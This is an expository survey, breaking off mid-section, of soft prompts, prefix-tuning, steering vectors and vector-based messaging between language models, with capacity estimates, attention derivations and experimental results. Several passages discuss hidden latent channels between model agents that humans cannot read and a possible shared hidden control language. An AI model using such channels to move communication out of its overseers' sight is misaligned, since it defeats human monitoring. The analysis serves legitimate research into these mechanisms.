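# Soft prompts, steering vectors and activation-based communication as non-linguistic control channels in language models

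## What would count as controlling a language model below the level of language?

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. People mostly control these models by typing instructions, which become part of the text the model continues. Between input and output, though, the model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can supply or change these vectors directly. Researchers place learned vectors in the input (soft prompts), add vectors to the model's internal states (steering vectors), or pass vectors from one model to another in place of text (latent messages).

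Each of these is a control channel, a way for an outside signal to change what a model does without changing its weights, the numbers set in training. A text prompt is also a control channel, with the advantage that people can usually read it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes AI agents that exchange internal states as "leaving the human codebook", which gives the agents more bandwidth but prevents third parties from reading the exchange. Such vectors might also form a hidden control language, a single non-human code that would work on many models. Whether anything deserves that name depends on where a vector can enter a model and what it does there.

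### From a sentence to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the unfinished sentence "Water boils at one hundred" into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. This example treats each of the five words as one token. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector learned during training, in a table. In Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, according to the table of model sizes in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026).

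Each of the five positions now has a vector of its own. This is the start of the residual stream, the running sum at a token position which each layer reads and adds to. The vector found at one position and one layer is an activation. In the notation of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, slightly simplified, a layer makes two additions to the activation $h_i$ at position $i$:

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad h_i^{\mathrm{next}} = \tilde{h}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{h}_i).$$

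The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. To compute attention at "hundred", the model multiplies the activation there by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the activation at every position by two other matrices to get a key and a value. The model then scores how well the query matches each of the five keys, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. If the key at "boils" matches the query well, the value at "boils" makes up much of what "hundred" receives, and the activation at "hundred" may then reflect that the number is a temperature. A mask prevents information from flowing back from "hundred" to "boils".

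After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "hundred" by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and "degrees" should rank high. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Because of the mask, the keys and values of the first five tokens stay the same when "degrees" is added, so the software stores them in the KV cache and computes only the new position. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of communication between models through internal states, distinguishes the prefill phase, in which the model processes a whole prompt at once and fills the cache, from the decode phase, in which it produces one token at a time. During decoding, the new position receives information from earlier positions only through the cache.

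### Where a vector can enter

Each token in a text prompt enters the model as a row of the embedding table, whether the prompt is a polite request or gibberish. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, distinguish an explicit space of vocabulary tokens, which they describe as human-readable, from a latent space of continuous hidden states. But a random string of tokens belongs to the explicit space even though nobody can read it. Vocabulary is therefore a better dividing line than readability for defining control below the level of language, and unreadable strings of tokens still count as text prompts.

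The earliest place to bypass the vocabulary is the input, where software can skip the embedding table and put some other vector of 4,096 numbers where a token's embedding would go. A soft prompt does this with vectors found by training. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens supplies 128,000 points in this space, and a soft prompt can use any point between them or far outside them. Text is a special case of this kind of input, because if a soft prompt's vector matches a row of the table, the model computes exactly what it would for the ordinary token.

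A vector can also be added to the activations partway through the model's computation. Someone picks a layer and one or more positions and replaces each activation $h_i$ there with $h_i + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. This doesn't lengthen the sequence. Zhu and Zhu explain that a prompt adds discrete tokens that later tokens attend to, whereas steering changes continuous states that are already there. Later layers at the same position then work on the altered activation, and later positions receive the change through the keys and values that those layers compute.

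The last entry point is the KV cache. Software can insert keys and values for positions that never held a token, and the next query will attend to them as it would to any others. Some latent messages consist of cache entries, while others consist of embeddings or hidden states. Prefix-tuning, a kind of soft prompt, also uses the cache, supplying learned vectors at every layer. Cache entries are awkward to move because keys can encode the position at which the model computed them. Liu lists mismatched positions among the recurring failures.

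These channels all require access to the model's internals. Customers of commercial chat services can type text prompts but usually cannot read or change activations, which is one reason research on these channels relies on open-weight models.

### How much a vector could carry

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits, about the most that a text of nearly 3,900 tokens could carry. The KV cache is larger still. For each token in Llama 3 8B, it holds 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values at each of 32 layers, or about a million bits in total.

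Papers often compare how many bits a token and a hidden state can carry. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers, a bandwidth gap of roughly 2,700 times. Liu gives 15 to 17 bits for a token and more than 40,000 for a hidden state, but adds that a message of many tokens can carry more than a single token and that "representation richness is not the same as useful information".

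The caution matters because the large numbers measure storage. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) makes the assumptions explicit. It writes the capacity of $n$ text tokens as $n\log_2|V|$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and the capacity of $m$ vectors as

$$m \, d_{\mathrm{eff}} \log_2 B,$$

where $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that have an effect and $B$ is the number of values that remain distinguishable in each. The formula also assumes that every combination of values can occur. If only 100 of the 4,096 coordinates had an effect, with four distinguishable values each (invented numbers, for illustration), the vector would carry 200 bits, about as much as twelve tokens.

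An activation may convey less information than its size in memory suggests, for several specific reasons. An activation that the model computes from a text depends only on that text and the weights. Five tokens allow at most $128{,}000^5$ different inputs, so the activation at "hundred" can convey no more than 85 bits about the sentence. Soft prompts and steering vectors are not bound by this limit, since they need not come from any text, but their extra capacity is useful only if the model responds differently to different vectors, and often it does not. In one standard design that Xiao and Zhu describe, each part of a layer normalizes its input before working on it, so doubling every number in an activation leaves that part's output the same. And if the output is a yes or a no, an observer learns at most one bit from it. Capacity is therefore only an upper limit, and experiments on behavior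 are needed to show how much of it a model uses.

### Three claims

Some claims about these channels need much stronger evidence than others, and they are easy to confuse. The weakest claim is that a signal other than text works, meaning that when someone inserts a vector, the model's behavior changes as intended. Comparing runs with and without the vector can establish this. We should expect some vectors to work, since the model's layers compute only with vectors.

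A stronger claim is that such a signal can do something that no text can. An experiment can only show that a vector outperforms the texts the researchers tried, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $10^{102}$ different texts of twenty tokens. Ruling out the rest takes a mathematical argument. A vector that achieves in one position what a text achieves in fifty can be mistaken for evidence of this claim, but it only saves space and computation.

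The boldest claim is that many models share one code for such signals. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) proposes an engineered version, a single shared space of KV caches. Each model gets two adapters, one that translates its own cache into the shared space and one that translates back. Ten models need twenty adapters, whereas a separate translator for each sender-receiver pair would require ninety. The shared space is a common code, but a model can use it only after adapters have been fitted to that model. A universal hidden language in the strong sense would already work in models without adapters.

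A steering vector's success in one model is weak evidence that it will work in another. Xiao and Zhu list Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 each, so a vector from one can be added to the others without causing an error. But their training doesn't ensure that the 512th number in the vector plays the same role in all three. Liu warns that arrays of the same shape may encode incompatible features. Text avoids the problem because each model converts the same string with its own tokenizer and embeddings.

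### Five tests for a shared control language

There seems to be no published definition of such a language. Yu and colleagues call latent space "machine-native" but give no test for when its contents count as a language. Despite its name, neuralese need not be such a language. The forum post *What is neuralese?* describes it as a stream of numbers that a model would use for its own reasoning in place of a readable chain of thought, and these numbers need not mean anything to a second model.

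The nearest published criteria come from research on emergent language. Much of that work builds on the signaling game, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener picks it out from several. In *Emergent Language*, a review of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) define an emergent language as communication that artificial agents develop by interacting, without anyone programming it in advance. The features of meaning they consider include grounding (signals connect to things in the agents' world), compositionality (the meaning of a whole follows from its parts), consistency and generalization. They also point out that encouraging agents to communicate does not automatically produce anything like a natural language.

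These criteria only partly fit soft prompts and steering vectors. The taxonomy of Peters and colleagues covers discrete symbols, and a vector that a researcher has trained or calculated did not emerge from interaction between models. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) connect models that write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. They claim hidden communication between the models, but not an emergent language or a task-independent protocol, because they trained the channel separately for each task.

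The five tests below are therefore working criteria with no official standing in the field. A signal would have to pass all of them to support the claim that many models share one code.

1. The signal has a reliable effect. It shifts behavior in the same direction across many different inputs, and it does so better than a random vector of the same size. An average shift is weak evidence if it hides many inputs on which nothing happens or the opposite happens.

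2. It carries content that text does not carry. The fair comparison is with the best text prompt that a serious search can find. A code that only repackages instructions in a compact form could still be useful, but it would be a compressed version of an existing language.

3. The model uses that specific content. A receiving model might do better with any message at all, for instance because the extra vectors give it more computation. Gazzaev and colleagues separate the two possibilities. Let $Y(x,z)$ be 1 if the receiver answers question $x$ correctly when given message $z$, and 0 otherwise. Their presence effect is the average of $Y(x,z(x)) - Y(x,\varnothing)$, the right message against none. Their content effect is the average of $Y(x,z(x)) - Y(x,z(x'))$, where $z(x')$ is a mismatched message, a well-formed one made from a different question. A message that merely made the receiver more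 confident could show the former without the latter. End-task accuracy alone cannot tell them apart, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also notes.

4. Its parts combine predictably. If one signal makes answers formal and another makes them short, the two together should make answers formal and short, and the same should hold for pairs that nobody fitted together. One can always add two vectors. Whether their effects add is another matter, since attention and the MLPs are not linear.

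5. It functions in models to which nobody fitted it. Liu asks evaluators to separate memorization of one sender-receiver pair from transfer to unseen pairs. Transfer comes in degrees. The strongest case is a vector that works in a new model unchanged. A weaker case needs an alignment map, a fitted function that carries vectors from one model's space into another's; fitting one takes data from the new model, so some of the success belongs to the map. This test is also separate from the one on combination. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports that artificial codes can extend to new combinations without having recognizable parts, although codes with clearer parts are easier for new agents to learn, including agents of a different design.

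## How do soft prompts control a model, and how much can they carry?

Training adjusts the vectors of a soft prompt to fit examples of the desired behavior, much as it would adjust a model's weights, but leaves the weights fixed.

### Training a soft prompt

Suppose a developer wants a model to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". The developer freezes all the weights and creates $k$ vectors, each as wide as a token embedding, filled with random numbers or with copies of real tokens' embeddings. For each review in the training set, the software places the $k$ vectors in front of the review's own embeddings and runs the model as usual. It then computes the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how a small change in each number would change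 the loss, runs from the output back through the frozen layers to the $k$ vectors. The software moves only those vectors a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, it tries to solve

$$\min_{s_1,\dots,s_k}\; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid s_1,\dots,s_k,x),$$

where $x$ is a review, $y$ is its label and $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the free vectors. Afterwards the same $k$ vectors go in front of every new review.

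For a model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has $20 \times 4{,}096 = 81{,}920$ parameters, or about 0.001% of an 8-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits per number it takes up about 160 kilobytes, against 16 gigabytes for the model. The savings in training are proportionally smaller, because each step still runs forward and backward through the whole model.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, named this input-level method prompt tuning. They tested it on T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion parameters, using SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. They trained their standard soft prompt of 100 vectors for 30,000 steps on one task. Prompt tuning did worse than fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, in the smaller models, but matched it at 11 billion parameters with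 less than 1/20,000 of the task-specific parameters. The largest model also did well with a single vector, while most of the smaller ones needed about 20.

The same paper found that T5-Large with a soft prompt beat GPT-3 with text prompts, even though GPT-3 is over 220 times larger. This is poor evidence that the vectors carried something text could not, because the models differed and GPT-3 was given a task description or a few examples, while the soft prompt was trained on a whole labeled dataset.

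### Vectors at every layer

In prompt tuning, the trained vectors affect the deeper layers only through what the frozen model computes from them. Prefix-tuning, introduced a few months earlier in *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), does not have this restriction. It adds positions before the input and trains their keys and values directly at every layer. For Llama 3 8B, a prefix of 20 positions would have $20 \times 2{,}048 \times 32$ parameters, or about 1.3 million, sixteen times as many as a soft prompt of the same length.

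Li and Liang adapted GPT-2 to turn data tables into sentences and BART, another early language model, to summarize news articles. On restaurant descriptions, a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the medium-sized GPT-2 scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written reference texts, while fine-tuning scored 68.2. When they trained only input embeddings, as in prompt tuning, the score fell to 48.1 with one vector and about 62 with ten or twenty. This fits Lester and colleagues' finding that input-level vectors work poorly in small models, since the medium-sized GPT-2 has 345 million parameters. On summarization, a prefix with 0.1% of the parameters did worse than fine-tuning, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, another overlap measure.

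Training the prefix numbers directly proved unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller matrix and a network that expands it into the prefix, then kept only the prefix. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this indirect method matters because it ties each key to its value, which reduces the number of training examples needed.

Text prompts are a special case of soft prompts, which are a special case of prefixes, because a prefix can hold the keys and values that the model computes from a soft prompt. This ordering doesn't show how much a model can gain from the additional options that soft prompts and prefixes allow.

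### How much text fits into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a soft prompt can store. For each text, they froze the model and trained a single new vector, placed before the text, to raise the probability of each next token. They then looked for the longest texts that a model could restore from the vector with 99% of the tokens correct.

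The texts were books from Project Gutenberg, which the models had probably seen in training; fan fiction published after October 2024, which they had not seen; and random sequences of dictionary words. The longest texts, in tokens, were as follows.

| Model | Books | Fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
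| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The models did no better on books than on fan fiction, so memorization of the books during training cannot explain the result. Random words were harder, because a model can predict much of a novel unaided and the vector has to supply only the rest. This suggests that the limit depends on how much information the vector must supply. The text's cross-entropy measures this information. It is the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over the text's tokens, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token without the vector. A token with a probability of one half adds one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten.

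Kuratov and colleagues found that each model has a roughly constant limit on how many such bits one vector can carry. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty from books and about 4,500 from random words, although the random texts were half as long. The model can restore a text if its cross-entropy is below the limit. With a higher-entropy text, the vector still removes about the same number of bits, and the rest of the uncertainty remains. The vector takes up 65,536 bits of memory, so by this measure the model used about 7% of it.

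The number of tokens a vector can carry does not depend only on its width. Models with about a billion parameters ranged from 128 to 512 tokens per vector, and the older but larger Pythia-2.8B reached only 128. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B restored 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, compared with the 8,192 that strict proportion would have given.

To get the headline figure, Kuratov and colleagues scored each prediction with the correct preceding tokens in place, even after an error. A text of 1,568 tokens can contain 15 errors and still pass, and in free generation an early error might corrupt everything after it. The vectors also take a lot of computation to find, since each needs its own optimization run. The researchers note that encoders, networks that compress a text in one pass, had rarely achieved more than a tenfold reduction without loss.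 Most importantly, a text prompt can also make a model reproduce a passage, by containing it. The experiment therefore shows that a vector can store information extremely densely, but leaves open whether it can carry anything that text cannot.

Soft prompts do carry more per position than text, though. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they used a single freely chosen vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs without searching exhaustively.

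### What a prefix does to one attention head

It is easier for a soft prompt to make a model recite a fixed text than to change how the model processes new inputs. To change that processing, the prompt's vectors must work through attention, which limits what they can do.

An attention head is a unit of the attention mechanism with its own queries, keys and values. Let $e_{ij}$ be the exponential of the score between the query at position $i$ and the key of content token $j$. Then $j$ receives the share $A_{ij} = e_{ij} / \sum_r e_{ir}$ of the attention, and the head's output at position $i$ is $t_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value at $j$.

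Now put one prefix vector in front, with value $v_s$ and exponentiated score $e_{is}$. It takes a share $a_i = e_{is} / (e_{is} + \sum_r e_{ir})$ of the attention. The numbers $e_{ij}$ for the content tokens stay as they were, and only the total by which the head divides them has grown. So each content token's share shrinks by the same factor:

$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = a_i v_s + (1-a_i)\,t_i.$$

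In "Water boils at one hundred", suppose "hundred" gives 60% of its attention to "boils" and 20% to "Water". If a prefix takes half of the total, these shares become 30% and 10%. "Boils" still gets three times as much as "Water", and no prefix can change that ratio in this head. The prefix also pushes the head's output in the direction $v_s$, which is the same for every input. The input affects only the strength of the push, through $a_i$.

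Petrov and colleagues derived this result for prefixes. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that it also holds for soft prompts at the first layer, where a soft prompt acts exactly as a one-layer prefix. The paper also proves that in a network consisting of one such head, every prefix changes the output for at least one input. Ordinary text prompts face the same limit.

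The formula also implies a trade-off, because a prefix can have a strong effect only by taking attention away from the content. When $a_i$ is close to 1, the content hardly matters. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for text prompts much longer than the task. With such a prompt, there is a high probability that the model gives the same answer to all queries that have the same length and the same last token. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) redesigns the method to decouple the prefix from attention.

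With a longer prefix of, say, 20 vectors, the push can be any weighted mix of 20 values. The weights depend on the query, so different inputs could in principle receive different pushes. Trained prefixes seem to make little use of this. Petrov and colleagues found that the distribution of attention across the prefix hardly changed from one input to another. They hypothesize that this is because each vector has to be trained both to attract attention and to set the direction of the push.

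After the first layer, a prefix can change the relative attention among content tokens, because the push changes the activations from which the next layer computes its queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues derived the effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. The prefix rescales the original score between two positions and adds terms that each depend on only one of those positions. It can make a certain kind of token more conspicuous to all later positions, but it cannot create a new rule about which tokens should attend to which, as a change to the weights can. Nobody has extended the derivation to real models, which have MLPs between their attention layers and dozens of layers in all.

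### Eliciting skills and adding new ones

If a prefix mostly shifts a model's activations in a fixed direction, it should be good at selecting among tasks the model can already do, but bad at teaching it any task that needs new attention patterns. Petrov and colleagues tested this on very small transformers they trained from scratch.

A model with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning it to sort in descending order reached 85%, but prefix-tuning reached 0%. After prefix-tuning, the model still attended to the smallest digits first, as it had learned to do for ascending order. Another model, with four heads, had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit, adding two), but its inputs didn't indicate which one to perform, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix raised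 accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. The prefix seems to select among tasks the model has already learned, since the activations formed a separate cluster for each task with a prefix but showed no relation to the upcoming task without one.

Prefix-tuning sometimes works even on tasks that a model has never seen, where a switch that only selects among learned tasks would be of little use. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of 12 vectors reached 93% accuracy on a new task that combined two of them, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. It reached only 1% on a task that required a new operation, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. A shortage of parameters does not explain this failure. In a four-layer model with the same training, a small change to the MLP weights, trained with LoRA, reached 92% accuracy on the counting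 task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

The one-layer sorting result adds little to the derivation, which applies almost directly to a one-layer model. The counting result is more informative because it comes from deeper models, where the mathematics does not rule out success. But these are toy models with few skills. A large language model has so many skills that a task which looks new may well be a combination of old ones. Petrov and colleagues claim only that prefixes are "potentially less expressive" than fine-tuning, and they leave large models to future work.

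Prompt tuning on T5 offers some evidence at a larger scale. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in texts, and every answer began with a special marker token. On many tasks, three of the five model sizes never produced a valid label with soft prompts and scored 0%. Lester and colleagues had expected fine-tuning to overcome the habit of starting with a marker easily. After they trained the models further to continue ordinary text, prompt tuning worked reliably at every size. The largest model was again an exception and did well even without the extra training.

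Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) find a similar limit using a different argument in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. In their account, a trained network behaves like a Bayesian predictor. It starts with a probability for each kind of task that occurred in training and uses the prompt as evidence about which kind it now faces. This evidence can shift probability among those kinds of task, but it cannot raise a probability that started at zero. From this they derive criteria for when an optimal prompt exists and when the weights must change.

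This restriction has benefits, because fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can overwrite a model's general abilities, while a soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Lester and colleagues trained a soft prompt and a fine-tuned model on questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested them on questions from school textbooks. The soft prompt scored 66.8 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and the fine-tuned model scored 54.3. Fine-tuning did slightly better on two of the six test sets. Li and Liang saw the same pattern when they tested GPT-2 on categories of tables missing from the training data. With the medium-sized model, the prefix scored 45.6 on BLEU and fine-tuning scored 27.7. With the large model, the scores were closer, at 47.7 and 43.1.

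If prompts and prefixes mainly elicit skills a model already has, then a prompt that gets harmful output from a safety-trained model is probably using a skill that the training left in place. Petrov and colleagues infer that current alignment methods mask undesirable skills rather than remove them. This inference depends on how well findings from toy models apply to large ones.

### What the universality theorems need

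Several theorems seem to contradict all this. In a follow-up, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that one frozen attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, as accurately as one likes, given the right prefix. For an input vector $x$, the core of their construction computes

$$f(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda \langle x, p_k \rangle}\, c_k,$$

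where $\langle x, p_k \rangle$ is the dot product, which on a sphere is larger the closer $x$ lies to $p_k$. Each of the $N$ prefix vectors encodes a point $p_k$ on the sphere and an output value $c_k$. The closer the input lies to a point, the more that point's value counts, and a larger $\lambda$ confines each point's influence to its surroundings. With enough points, the sum can follow any continuous function, much as a dense grid of height readings can describe a landscape.

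The derivation for one head still holds, because the input is a single vector and there are no relative weights among content tokens to change. The head produces different outputs by shifting its attention between prefix positions as the input changes. The trained prefixes in the 2023 paper caused little of this shifting.

The theorem holds only under special conditions. The word "pretrained" in its title refers to weights set by hand to suit the proof. The inputs must lie on a sphere, though normalization inside real transformers has a similar effect. The worst problem is the prefix length, because the proof's upper bound on the length needed grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $m$, the dimension of the sphere, is at least 8. For $m = 8$ the bound grows as $\epsilon^{-378}$, so halving the error multiplies it by $2^{378}$, more than $10^{113}$.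 Shorter prefixes may suffice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a prefix of 20 or even 20 million vectors.

Hsu and Lai (2026) remove the need for special weights in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. They show that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions if it is given a suitable soft prompt, which they calculate by solving systems of linear equations. The prompted network works like a classical statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known values nearby. The length of the prompt, the size of the numbers in it and the width of the network trade off against one another.

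A random network has no skills to elicit, so the function must come from the prompt. The whole group of theorems should therefore be read as showing that attention can look things up in a table and that a soft prompt can be that table. Petrov and colleagues made the same point in 2023 about their own construction, in which a single vector specifies the answer to every possible one-token question. They noted that anyone who already had such a table would not need to train anything. The theorems leave open whether gradient descent could find such prompts for a language model with ordinary trained weights.

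*Ask, and it shall be given* proves a universality result for prompting in general, not just for prompts made of vectors. It shows that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. Again, this transformer exists in principle and is not one that anybody has trained.

Text and vectors do differ once the length of the text is limited. Yu, Liu and colleagues prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible list of answers from text prompts of polynomial length (at most a fixed power of the length of the answers). They cite earlier theoretical work showing that soft prompts can make a suitable transformer memorize any finite dataset. Counting makes the limit on text plausible. There are about $10^{102}$ prompts of twenty tokens, while 400 yes-or-no questions have $2^{400}$,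 or about $10^{120}$, possible lists of answers, so most of those lists have no twenty-token prompt of their own. A single vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible settings, more than enough to give each list its own setting if the model responds differently to enough of them.

This is the kind of mathematical argument the second test requires, but it concerns memorizing arbitrary answers, and useful behaviors are rarely arbitrary. Yu, Liu and colleagues also prove that finding the best text prompt of polynomial length is NP-hard. No known method can do this efficiently in every case, so a search may well miss the best prompt.

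## How do steering vectors control a model, and how reliably?

Steering vectors usually take less compute to make than soft prompts, because the most common method only requires averaging activations over a few hundred example texts, with no gradient descent.

### The mean-difference recipe

Suppose a developer wants a model to give shorter answers. The developer collects a few hundred questions and writes each one in two versions, with and without the sentence "The answer should be brief" at the end. The software runs the model on both versions and records the activation at one layer, at the last token of the input. The mean-difference vector is the average activation with the added sentence minus the average without it:

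$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{-}).$$

When someone later asks a question without the added sentence, the software adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the average activation be $(3,2)$ with the added sentence and $(1,2)$ without it, so that $v = (3,2) - (1,2) = (2,0)$. The second coordinate, which might reflect the topic of the question, cancels because both sets contain the same questions. If a new question produces the activation $(2,1)$ and the developer sets $\alpha = 0.5$, the activation becomes $(2,1) + 0.5\,(2,0) = (3,1)$. Its first coordinate equals the average for texts that ask for brevity, and its second coordinate is unchanged.

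Averaging also removes whatever differs from one positive example to the next. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) made vectors for instructions about format, length and wording. One instruction told the model to end its answer with a particular sentence, which varied between examples. Steering worked less well for this instruction, probably because an averaged vector can encode that the answer should end with a particular sentence, but not which one.

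A vector can have the opposite of the intended effect. When the researchers made vectors from requests to avoid a certain word, adding them raised the probability of that word, presumably because every request mentioned it. They got the desired result by subtracting a vector made from requests to include the word.

Earlier steering vectors were made from less text but for more specific aims. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) traces the method back to Subramani and colleagues (2022), who searched, one text at a time, for a vector that would make a frozen model reproduce a whole sentence. Turner and colleagues (2023) got a vector from a single pair of prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues (2024) used a dataset of contrasting pairs, a method they called contrastive activation addition. Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to character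 traits and called the results persona vectors.

### Layer, position and strength

The developer must choose the layer, the token positions and the strength $\alpha$. Researchers mostly choose the layer by trial. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, tried four layers and five strengths in each of four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A vector that switches the language of the answer worked best at early layers, while one for conciseness worked best nearer the middle. The language vector scored close to zero in every model at the latest layer they tried, whatever the strength.

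Mack and Turner hypothesize that depth might matter because early layers compute simple meaningful features, middle layers turn these into a plan for the answer, and the last layers turn the plan into tokens. A change near the end would then come too late to affect the plan. But steering the middle layers is not a rule that fits every model. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) measured where a model's activations respond to an instruction. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the response was strongest between layers 5 and 20. In larger models it was concentrated in a few layers, towards the front in Llama and towards the back in Alibaba's Qwen models. Even in the small Llama model, steering at nearly all layers worked better than steering only where the response was strongest.

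Researchers also differ in which token positions they add the vector to. Stolfo and colleagues add it at every token, because earlier work had found that models follow an instruction less closely as the answer gets longer. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, add it only while the model generates its answer, so it doesn't affect how the model processes the question.

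Strength values are not comparable across models. Kang and colleagues scaled all their vectors to length one but still needed $\alpha$ between 1 and 8 for Llama models and between 10 and 80 for Qwen models, because vectors from the two families differ greatly in size before scaling. Within one model, increasing the strength can gradually increase the effect. When Stolfo and colleagues increased the strength of a conciseness vector in Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, the answers became steadily shorter.

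If the vector is too strong, the text degenerates into repetition or nonsense. The two-dimensional example shows one way this can happen. Suppose two questions produce the activations $(2,1)$ and $(1,4)$, which point about 49 degrees apart. With $\alpha = 50$ the activations become $(102,1)$ and $(101,4)$, less than 2 degrees apart. Since normalization removes differences in length, later layers receive almost the same input for both questions, with little information besides the vector. A prefix that takes nearly all of the attention causes a similar problem. Even a moderately strong vector may degrade the text by producing activations unlike any that the later layers encountered in training.

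One remedy is to calculate the strength separately for each activation. Let $u = v/\lVert v \rVert$ be the steering direction scaled to length one, and let $\bar z$ be the average of $h \cdot u$ over texts that contain the instruction. For their format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues add $c\,u$, where

$$c = \bar z - h \cdot u.$$

In the example, $u = (1,0)$ and $\bar z = 3$. An activation of $(2,1)$ gets a push of 1 and ends at $(3,1)$, while an activation of $(0,4)$ gets a push of 3 and ends at $(3,4)$. If the first coordinate is already 5, the formula lowers it by 2. This prevents the enormous pushes described above, though nonsensical tokens and repetition still occurred in a few cases.

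### How often steering fails or reverses

Stolfo and colleagues tested steering on format instructions, such as writing in lowercase or in JSON, in four models with up to 9 billion parameters. When the input did not mention the format, about 10% of answers met the requirement by chance, and steering raised this to about 30%. Putting the instruction in the input worked far better, with 60% to 90% of answers meeting the requirement, depending on the model. Adding the vector to the written instruction brought a significant further gain in two of the four models.

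*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), also found that prompting outperformed all the methods it tested that steer through activations. These included mean-difference vectors, which were much better at detecting a concept than at producing it. Such comparisons favor text because they measure how well each method reaches a goal already stated in words. They do not show whether a prompt could reproduce everything a vector does.

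An average gain can also hide many failures on individual inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked at single questions. They took 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one trait or attitude, and made a vector for each dataset from 250 questions. They added the vectors to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at layer 13 with $\alpha = 1$. If the trait is honesty and the question is whether the sky is often blue, "Yes" is the answer that shows the trait and "No" is the one that does not. For each of 500 test questions they calculated

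$$m = \mathrm{score}(y^{+}) - \mathrm{score}(y^{-}),$$

where the scores are the model's raw scores for the two answers before the softmax, and compared $m$ with and without steering.

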